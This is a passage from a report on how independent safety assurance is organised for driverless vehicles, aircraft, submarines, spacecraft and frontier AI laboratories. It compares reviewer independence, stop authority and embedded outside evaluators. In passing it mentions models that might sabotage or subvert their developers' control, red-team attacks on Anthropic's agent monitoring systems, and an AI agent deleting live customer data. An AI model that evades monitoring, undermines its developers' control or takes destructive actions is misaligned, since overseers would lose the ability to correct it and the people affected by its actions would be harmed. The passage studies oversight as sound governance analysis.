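- **Financial:** the engineering team does not control their budget, so it cannot end an awkward review by cutting off the money.

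Not every user of the standard has to meet all three kinds of independence. The 2012 edition defines independent verification and validation in an informative annex, which means the definition is guidance (IEEE, 2012). Some buyers make the definition compulsory. Malaysian government guidance, in JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, tells outside reviewers of software projects to preserve all three kinds from the requirements stage through maintenance.

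The distinctions help explain the delivery company's lost seven weeks. Its assurance team may have had its own manager, but engineering delays determined how long the team could work, so it lacked managerial independence over its schedule. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the same problem in software projects. Large changes and critical deadlines are reasons to widen an independent review regardless of cost, but deadlines and tight budgets put pressure on managers to narrow it.

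A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. A university laboratory hired by the head of engineering may think for itself but still hope for another contract. An internal assurance department with its own budget and schedule is under no such pressure, but if it relies on the engineering team's data and simulator, it will miss many of the same defects as the engineers.

### Shared blind spots

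Suppose that the delivery vehicle contains 200 serious defects during development. The engineers miss 10% of them, and a reviewer then misses 30% of those that remain. The number that reach the street is:

200 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 6

The multiplication treats the 20 defects that the engineers missed as an ordinary sample, of which any careful reviewer would find 70%. But the engineers missed them for reasons, and some of those reasons may apply to the reviewer too. Suppose that the reviewer is bound to miss half of the 20, because both sides use the same data, tools or assumptions. Those 10 escape, along with 30% of the other 10:

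10 + (10 × 0.30) = 13

More than twice as many defects escape, although the reviewer worked just as hard. The reviewer now misses 65% of the defects the engineers left behind. Greater diligence would help only slightly, since a reviewer who found every defect outside the shared blind spots would still miss the 10 inside them. If the same reviewer, no more diligent than before, shared only a quarter of the engineers' blind spots, 5 + (15 × 0.30) = 9.5 defects would escape on average. Halving the overlap therefore lets fewer defects escape than making the reviewer perfect at everything else.

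The numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate its own. It can plant known faults to see how many a reviewer catches, but the people who plant them will tend to choose faults they can imagine. The company won't learn about defects that everyone misses until something goes wrong.

Reviewers who report to different managers can still share the engineers' assumptions. For example, the delivery company's assurance department could meet I3 in full but test the vehicles in the engineering team's simulator, where cyclists never get off and push their bicycles. Both teams would then pass a vehicle that cannot recognise a person walking a bicycle across the road, which is roughly what Uber's system failed to do in Tempe. A short track test with someone pushing a bicycle might reveal this fault, but changing the reporting lines would not.

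The assurance team can therefore reduce the overlap by listing hazards itself before it reads the engineers' list, collecting some of its own data and building some of its own tests. Sion and April's coding experiment gives modest support to this approach, although their results with a checker from another AI provider suggest that changing providers does not guarantee different judgments.

### Rules for the individual assessor

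UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, comes closest to Koopman's definition. That is no coincidence, because he was the lead technical contributor to it. The current text is the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). As Koopman describes the rules, they cover the assessor's personal position as well as their place in the organisation:

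- Assessors must disclose any potential conflict of interest.
- They must disclose the basis for the claim that they are technically competent.
- They must not have taken part in the engineering development.
- Their chain of management must be sufficiently independent of the design team's.
- For life-critical systems, an outside body must accredit their independence, and that body must itself hold accreditation for evaluating assessors.

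The rule about prior involvement applies even to people who feel no pressure. An engineer who moves from the delivery company's detector team to its assurance team should not assess the detector, because she would be assessing her own work. The rule also restricts consultants. An outside firm may either help the company prepare for an assessment or conduct the assessment itself, but the assessment is no longer independent if the same team does both.

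The first edition of UL 4600 (2020) allowed the independent assessor to be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, though Koopman encouraged companies to use a third party. His unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) says the same. UL revised the passages on external and independent assessment in the second edition of March 2022, so a company should check the current clauses before it appoints one of its own staff.

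The guide also describes a limited role for the independent assessor, who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each part can be traced to the rest. Experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. They are best placed to see a deep flaw, but they are also the most likely to share the assumption behind it. Outsiders cannot easily make up for this, because the standard does not require a company to publish its safety case, and a company may not even announce that it complies.

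Even a well-chosen assessor achieves little if managers can ignore the verdict. Koopman asks whether the company puts the assessment in writing, and whether a negative one blocks the release, creates a list of compulsory repairs or is only advisory. He recommends that the company's stakeholders require a positive assessment before release, so that managers who want to launch on time have a reason to want to pass. He concedes that any incentive can misfire. Here the obvious risk is that managers pressure the assessor instead of fixing the vehicle, so the rules on conflicts of interest matter more as the verdict has more influence over the release.

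### Boeing and the delegated reviewers

Regulators can keep the assessor entirely separate from the company. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) divides the work among three parties: an applicant who wants to deploy a vehicle, an assessor who tests it, and an authority that decides. It requires the assessor to be independent of the other two, but notes that in the United States one party often acts as both applicant and assessor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long mixed the roles in American aviation by authorising employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out some of its certification work.

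The Boeing 737 MAX strained this arrangement. After Airbus announced the competing A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aeroplane. It could also have the result certified as a variant, which spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The new engines were larger than the airframe was designed for and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate.

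Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing first intended MCAS as a minor system for rare moments when the nose pitched steeply upwards. During development, the company gave it more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft in response to faulty sensor data. The pilots could not override it, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

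Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done much of the safety analysis and certification work that the agency nominally oversaw. They were expected to exercise judgement on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later published by the House transportation committee, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

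According to the congressional investigation, engineers inside the FAA also objected to how the certification was going, and their managers overrode them. This finding is more troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem through organisational separation, because the FAA was a separate institution with its own budget, managers and legal authority. It was formally further from Boeing than any I3 reviewer. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful collaboration had allowed trust to replace independent verification. But delegation had also worked during those decades without a disaster of this kind, which is a reason not to read too much into the case.

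Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 gave the FAA a say in whom a manufacturer may appoint to this work, and made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with them. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. In the terms of IEEE 1012, Boeing had improved managerial independence more than financial independence.

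The FAA has also varied how much it delegates. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with the agency and the company issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The certificates concern whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design, so these changes do not address design errors such as those in MCAS.

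### The case against maximum independence

One practical reason for the FAA to delegate was that Boeing's employees knew the aircraft best. The problem is sharper at AI laboratories. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most capable models by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the laboratories, and the gap between what insiders and outsiders can assess widens every year. They still recommend outside evaluators who do not need a developer's cooperation to gain access, but they do not explain where those evaluators would get the expertise.

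Lost expertise can cancel out the whole benefit of a fresh view. Return to the 20 defects that the delivery company's engineers missed, of which 13 also got past the internal reviewer. Suppose that an outside firm shares only 2 of the engineers' blind spots but, because it knows the system less well, misses 60% of the other 18:

2 + (18 × 0.60) = 12.8

The firm does almost exactly as well as the internal reviewer and probably costs more. In practice it may do worse, because outsiders have to wait for documents and permissions. A firm that spends half of a ten-week review waiting will tend to check whether the paperwork is complete, because it can finish that part.

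The company can use both reviewers. Suppose the 2 defects that the firm cannot see are among the 10 that the internal reviewer cannot see. Those 2 escape, and the firm also misses 60% of the other 8, or 4.8. Of the 10 defects that either could find, both miss 30% × 60%, or 1.8. In total, 8.6 defects escape, about a third fewer than with either reviewer alone. Using both helps because they miss different defects, so a second internal reviewer with the same simulator would add much less.

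ISO 26262 offers remedies for slow access and shallow review. It entitles reviewers to the relevant information and tools, and to support from the people who did the work. The person who leads the final assessment decides how broad and deep it should be. The assessment should be planned by the start of system-level development at the latest and proceed alongside it, which gives the assessor months to learn the system. The assessor may also appoint assistants who are closer to the project, as long as they did not write the documents under review. The assessor must weigh what the assistants say and remains responsible for the result.

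Assistants restore some of the expertise that independent assessors lack, but they can also bring the engineers' assumptions back into the review. An assessor can quickly learn how the detector works by asking an engineer, but asking the same engineer what could go wrong will produce much the same list that the engineering team already has.

### Matching the grade to the harm

No standard recommends the highest grade of independence for everything. Under IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, the required independence rises with the risk. Intertek (2026), which sells assessments and so has an interest in the subject, explains that peer review and separate roles may be enough at the lower levels. Higher levels increasingly call for separate management, and then for assessors who are independent of the development organisation. The stated purpose is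 to guard against confirmation bias as well as technical error.

A workable rule for autonomous systems is to set the grade of independence by the worst harm a failure could credibly cause. This is stricter than the ISO method, which also considers how often a dangerous situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. Those estimates usually come from the engineers whose work is under review, and it is easier to argue for lowering them than for lowering the severity rating. A driverless vehicle also has nobody on board to avoid the harm. The examples below use the delivery company and the AI agent that repairs faults on a company's live servers.

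| Worst credible harm | Minimum independence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A loss that the company can easily reverse | A different person from the author | Wrong arrival times in the delivery app |
| Serious loss without physical injury | Someone outside the team, with a different manager and some tests of their own | The AI agent deletes live customer data |
| Death or serious injury | A department with its own budget, schedule and data, plus an outside assessor who took no part in the design | A vehicle fails to detect a cyclist |
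| Many deaths from one failure | The same, plus a public authority or second outside body that runs its own tests | A faulty update disables the brakes of all 100 vehicles |

Someone outside the engineering department should confirm the choice of row, for the same reason that ISO requires I3 for every hazard analysis. At each grade, the reviewers also need to be competent in the relevant field and must not have bonuses or stock options that depend on the deployment date. The rule adds work because almost any software that steers a vehicle could kill somebody and will fall in the lower half of the table. A company can limit that work by grading each component separately, so that the delivery app does not receive the same review as the brakes.

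A company that cannot find sufficiently independent reviewers can instead reduce the harm its system can do. If the AI agent could only read the live servers and propose repairs for a person to apply, it could not delete the customer data itself, and a lighter review would be defensible. The delivery company could begin on a closed industrial site with nobody on foot while it looks for an outside assessor who understands cyclist detection.

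## Dividing work and authority between engineering and assurance teams

Reviewers who lose nothing from a delay can still fail if engineers decide what the reviewers see or managers may ignore their findings. An assurance team's power in practice depends on who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, whom it reports to, and whether it can stop a release. Few of the teams described below have stop authority, which is the power to halt a test, training run or release without the agreement of the people responsible for the schedule.

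### Safety engineers inside the product team

The cheapest arrangement puts safety engineers inside the product team and has a separate assessor judge the result. At the delivery company, two safety engineers would sit with the developers of the cyclist detector, and the head of engineering would appoint and pay them. They would see all the work, including unfinished designs, and could get a design changed in an afternoon because nobody had built it yet. An assessor from elsewhere would read the safety case and either sign it or refuse.

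An assessor who relies on the product team to label safety matters will mostly miss hazards the team has labelled as something else. Engineers at General Motors knew by 2005 that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position and stall the engine. They classed this as a customer convenience problem, so committees weighed the price of a better switch and did nothing for years. The slipped switch also disabled the airbags. The company began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, the lawyer General Motors hired to investigate, described meetings at which everyone nodded at a plan that nobody meant to carry out.

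A better final assessor would probably not have helped, because the switch never entered the safety process. So somebody outside the product team has to be able to reclassify a problem.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing at launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage from orbit, but managers did not pursue them, partly because foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights without causing a disaster.

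The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme controlled the money for its own safety work. The board recommended a technical authority that would set the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. The authority would be funded by headquarters, not the programme, and would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA now has one authority for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for crew health. A project manager can accept a safety risk only if these authorities formally agree that it is acceptable. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both the project's and the authorities' chains of command, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

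In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam could still break off certain parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. Their objection did not stop the launch, but unlike the engineers' objection the night before the *Challenger* launch, it was on record and one named person had to answer for rejecting it.

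The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* and lost nobody. That sounds like good evidence for the reform until one compares it with the earlier record of 2 disasters in 113 flights. At that rate, 22 safe flights in a row would still happen about two times in three:

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.67

NASA had also changed the tank and begun to inspect the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not show what the technical authority contributed. The authority's independence is also limited, because the officials who hold it work at the same centres as the project engineers and may hope for a job on the next project.

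### NASA's software checkers

NASA has a separate arrangement for software, the Independent Verification and Validation facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. It opened in 1993, following recommendations from the presidential commission on *Challenger* and the National Research Council. About 250 people there check the software of missions in which a fault could destroy a spacecraft or kill a crew. The programme reports to NASA's safety office rather than to the projects. One group builds detailed spacecraft simulations, so the facility can run flight software in conditions that engineers could not reproduce with the hardware.

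Under IEEE 1012, this arrangement gives the facility considerable technical and managerial independence. The facility cannot veto a launch, but it reports defects to the project and can take serious ones to the safety office, which has a say in the launch decision.

Counting the defects the facility has found would not show how much it helps, because the projects might have found many of them anyway. The facility can also help only with the software it examines. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds to navigators who expected newton seconds. The investigators listed inadequate verification of ground software among the contributing causes. Someone has to decide which programs are critical enough for an independent check, and may decide wrongly.

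### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving trial with 129 people on board. The most likely explanation is that a pipe joint burst in the engine room, the spray shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks. The shipyard had recently used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's brazed joints and found about 14% of them below standard. If the other joints were similar, about 420 of the roughly 3,000 in total were below standard.

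The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, before the end of that year. It covers only the parts that keep the water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson describes how SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties.

- The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and delivery, but may choose only among designs that the technical authority accepts.
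- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any departure from them.
- The safety and quality assurance organisation audits the work and checks that the evidence is complete.

The assurance organisation asks for what the Navy calls objective quality evidence: facts that someone else can verify, such as a measurement or a test record, rather than an engineer's confidence in a weld. The Navy does not certify the submarine without this evidence, even if the submarine is behind schedule. The audits also cover the headquarters that runs the programme.

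Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 21, so chance cannot explain the difference.

SUBSAFE deserves only part of the credit, because many of the 16 losses involved small, primitive boats from the first half of the century, and design, training and navigation improved later. A collision in January 2005 is more direct evidence of its value. The *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring many, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE exists to make that kind of recovery possible. It was never meant to prevent fires, such as the one a shipyard worker set aboard the *Miami* in 2012, which did so much damage that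 the Navy scrapped the submarine.

The programme also had weaknesses of its own. The Navy reviewed it in the mid-1980s out of concern that discipline had slipped, and gave safety and quality assurance an independent office only in 1985. A harder problem came to light in 2017. For about three decades, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, had falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. Three separate authorities had relied on the same false test records, so all three missed the fraud. The Navy might have exposed it decades earlier by cutting up and testing a few castings itself.

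### The three lines of corporate risk management

Banks and other large companies usually divide risk management into three lines. The operating teams form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. The second line, which includes risk managers and compliance officers, sets rules and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two work and reports to the board of directors so that the chief executive cannot easily suppress a finding.

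Jonas Schuett applied the three-lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the first line. Risk, legal, security and safety specialists would be the second, perhaps with an ethics board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argues for the third, an internal audit team. Directors who hear about safety only from executives cannot tell when the executives are wrong, and an audit team would give them another source of information. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

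Internal auditors check whether a process works. At the delivery company, they might discover that managers had waived nine of twelve safety findings, but they would not test a vehicle in the rain. They normally have no authority to stop a launch, so the board has to act on what they report.

The three lines model has a discouraging record in banking. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It had blurred responsibility, and staff in the second and third lines lacked the status to challenge the traders who made the money. Schuett acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that the model reduces risk. He recommends it mainly because it can reveal risks that nobody is responsible for. This is a real benefit, but an AI company could easily recreate the banks' problem,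 because its second line would have to challenge the researchers the company is most afraid of losing.

### Safety boards at vehicle companies

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the driverless-taxi company decides that its vehicles are ready. Specialists assess each kind of risk, and committees pass difficult questions to the Waymo Safety Board, which consists of senior executives. The board can hold back a launch, but it has little independence because its members work for the company that wants to launch.

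Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's researchers, but this is little evidence of how much the board contributes. A dispute in Austin, Texas, is a better test of who can make the company stop. In late 2025 the school district there counted about 20 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses. It asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off. The decision was Waymo's, and it declined. Soon afterwards it recalled its software to fix the fault.

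Aurora's *Out on the Road* (2021) divides the driverless-truck company's safety management system into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, the same four parts that airlines use. Aurora's description of these parts does not specify who can refuse a launch.

In the spring of 2025, Aurora began driving trucks in Texas with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said this was unnecessary for safety but complied. Although PACCAR had no formal role as an assessor, it could influence the deployment because Aurora depended on its trucks.

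### Safety bodies at AI laboratories

OpenAI promised to create a Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The group consists of staff who review the evidence on a model and recommend what to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the group's work on two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

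OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company plans to comply with Californian and European law. If a model's residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's advice informs this justification. Outside experts may also contribute, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to consult them.

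OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which also oversees severe risks for EU purposes, and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can also halt a release, under an agreement OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. This is the closest thing to stop authority at the three laboratories, because the committee does not need the chief executive's consent.

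A power that directors rarely use may not restrain anyone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, argues that early signs suggest the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than the agreements intended. It points to the Hugging Face incident, after which someone had to decide how quickly to resume work with the same models. The group relies on public information, so it may not know what the committee did in private. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving loss of control and a culture that puts rapid development before safety. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

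Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and shares the main decisions with the chief executive. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. A founder is hard to ignore, but he also stands to gain a great deal from the company's success, which makes him almost the opposite of an assessor in Koopman's sense. Anthropic also has an internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team that challenges its safety arguments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this team wrote its own review of the company's report on whether its models might sabotage their developers, and Anthropic showed an unredacted draft to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

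When a Google DeepMind model approaches a dangerous level of ability, internal councils review the company's response. They include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, and senior staff run both.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and credited it with relatively strong governance, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Ratings like these can compare what companies disclose and promise, but they can't show how often an internal body said no or what happened next, because the laboratories seldom publish the advice their executives receive.

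### Outside evaluators on the premises

Outside groups have tested AI models for several years, usually a finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face incident arose during development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by querying a model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but the point about timing still holds.

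Outside evaluators have also had little control over what they could say. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before METR could publish them, as METR (2026) disclosed.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. But as late as 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

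Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an agreement that Anthropic then reached with METR. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

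Other evaluators get less access than METR under Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, started in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier have publication rights like METR's but less access.

Payment also varies. METR takes no money from the companies for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts free access and computing credit. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work directly. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business.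 Faculty seems unlikely to meet that standard, because Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will study one large training run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to engineering than to assurance.

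The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. It has published unusually full terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- The work lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and desks.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
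- OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- The Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak with others, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

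The rules on conversations could matter more than the missing messages. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, Apollo may have to look for other evidence. It is, however, allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

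Employees may hesitate to talk in any case. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over what employees may tell outsiders.

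There is some evidence that researchers with access of this kind find real faults. In the spring of 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, which uncovered more. These short exercises succeeded because the task was specific and the researchers could try things themselves.

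Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and so much material to read that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the problem in their own report. Better access can give a small team more evidence than it can examine.

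None of the published terms allows an evaluator to stop a release. An evaluator can only report its findings and hope that the company's board, its customers or a government will act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings barely influence decisions.

### The arrangements compared

The table lists the usual answers to the five questions. Its entries for the product team describe the safety engineers and not the separate assessor, because the assessor's position varies.

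| Arrangement | Appointed by | Paid by | May see | Reports to | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers in a product team | Head of engineering | Engineering budget | Everything | Head of engineering | No, though the assessor might |
| NASA technical authority | NASA engineering, safety and medical leaders | Mostly funds outside the project | Everything | Its own chain, up to the administrator | Yes, unless a superior overrules it |
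| NASA software facility | NASA safety office | Mostly the agency | Software assigned to it | Safety office and project | No |
| SUBSAFE technical and safety authorities | Navy | Navy | All certification evidence | Their own chains in the Navy | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Internal audit (third line) | Board | Company, with the board's approval | Most company records | Board | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Company | Internal safety evidence | Chief executive | No, but the board can |
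| METR at Anthropic | METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Most internal systems | The public and Anthropic | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Transluce, except computing and equipment | Selected models and tests | The public and OpenAI's board committee | No |

In the Navy and NASA rows, a project needs the agreement of people outside it before it can proceed, so silence or missing evidence delays the launch. In the AI rows, a laboratory's release goes ahead unless an executive or director decides otherwise.

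### What a small company can copy

The delivery company has 40 employees and sends new software to its vehicles every week. It can't imitate the US Navy, which certifies a few submarines a year with specialists who spend their whole careers on them. If every update needed the ten weeks of assurance in the original plan, 52 updates would take 520 weeks of work a year, which would occupy ten assurance teams full time.

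A scope as narrow as SUBSAFE's would make the problem manageable. The company could define a small set of functions that prevent deaths, such as emergency braking and the rule that stops a vehicle when a sensor fails, and require full independent approval only for changes to those. If 6 of the 52 updates affect them and each needs two weeks of checking, the total falls to 12 weeks a year, which one small team could handle. The other 46 updates would go through ordinary tests. The technical authority would decide which group each update belongs in, since engineers in a hurry will tend to put theirs in the easier one.

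That boundary is harder to draw in software than on a submarine. Installing new bunks in the crew's quarters does not weaken a pipe joint in the engine room, but retraining a cyclist detector to work better in rain can make it work worse at dusk. The whole of a learned component therefore has to count as changed whenever it is retrained. The company can keep the critical set small only if a simpler, separate safeguard limits what the learned component can do. For the AI agent that repairs software, that safeguard could be a permission system that blocks the deletion of customer data regardless of the agent's output.

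The three roles need at least three people. A project manager is responsible for the schedule. The technical authority could be one senior engineer, who sets the limits for the critical functions. A third person checks the evidence, with an outside assessor for the most serious hazards. The board, not the head of engineering, should set the pay of the technical authority and the person who checks the evidence. In a company of 40, these two will still socialize with their colleagues and will lose their jobs too if the company runs out of money, so they will never be as independent as their counterparts in the Navy.

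Part of this division may be easier to enforce at a software company, which can configure its release system to block any update to a critical function unless the technical authority has approved it and the required test results are in place. Nobody then has to object in a meeting to stop the update. The system needs an emergency rule because an urgent safety fix may not be able to wait two weeks, and the company should record every use of that rule for the board.

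NASA's way of handling dissent is easy to copy. The technical authority needs a right to take a disagreement to the board in writing, and the chief executive should have to sign any decision to overrule it. The technical standards are harder to copy. The Navy knows how strong a hull casting must be and can measure its strength, but nobody has an equally settled figure for how often a detector may miss a cyclist. The delivery company's technical authority will therefore have to choose a limit and defend it to colleagues who know it is partly a matter of judgement.

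## Working together during development without losing independence

The delivery company's technical authority has to decide how often a detector may miss a cyclist, with no settled figure to copy. An honest choice is easiest before anyone knows how the detector performs. Once the engineers have measured a miss rate of 3%, a limit of 4% will start to look sensible. The engineering and assurance teams should therefore agree on as much as they can in the first weeks, a year before launch, when nobody has a result to defend.

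### A safety plan that survives a delay

A safety plan is a written agreement about which safety work the teams will do, when, and to what standard. At the delivery company, the project manager, the technical authority and the internal assessor would all sign it. It should cover at least the following:

- **Milestones:** the points that the project may pass only after a named person has reviewed stated evidence and approved, such as the first drive on a public street.
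- **Acceptance criteria:** the results that count as a pass, in numbers where possible.
- **Review time:** how long the assessor has, counted from the day the complete evidence arrives.
- **Changes:** who may alter the plan, and what reasons they may give.

The wording on review time makes a large difference when a project runs late. If the company's original plan had promised ten weeks from the arrival of complete evidence, the seven-week delay in engineering would have moved the launch instead of cutting the review:

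49 weeks of engineering + 10 weeks of assurance = launch after week 59

Managers could still shorten the review, but they would have to amend a signed document and explain why.

Acceptance criteria set early may be wrong, because nobody understands the system yet. The plan can let either team propose a change, as long as the reason concerns the hazard and not the schedule. It should require the board's approval for any change that loosens a criterion after the test results are in.

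### Starting the safety case at the concept stage

The Manchester workshop offers some evidence that regulators want assurance to begin during development. On 2 September 2024, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum brought together the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. They discussed robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and places at risk of fire.

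Abeywickrama and colleagues call an early-stage safety case "vital" in their account of the responses. It should contain systematic analyses of hazards and of security, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and show that the designers compared several solutions before choosing one. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a company can hardly show that it did so if it considered only one design.

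The comparison is useful only while the company can still afford the alternatives. Suppose a camera on the front corner of the delivery vehicle would see around parked vans sooner than one on the roof. If an assessor points this out in week 5, the company only has to change a drawing, but by week 43 it would have to rebuild its vehicles, and the assessor will probably have to settle for a software workaround.

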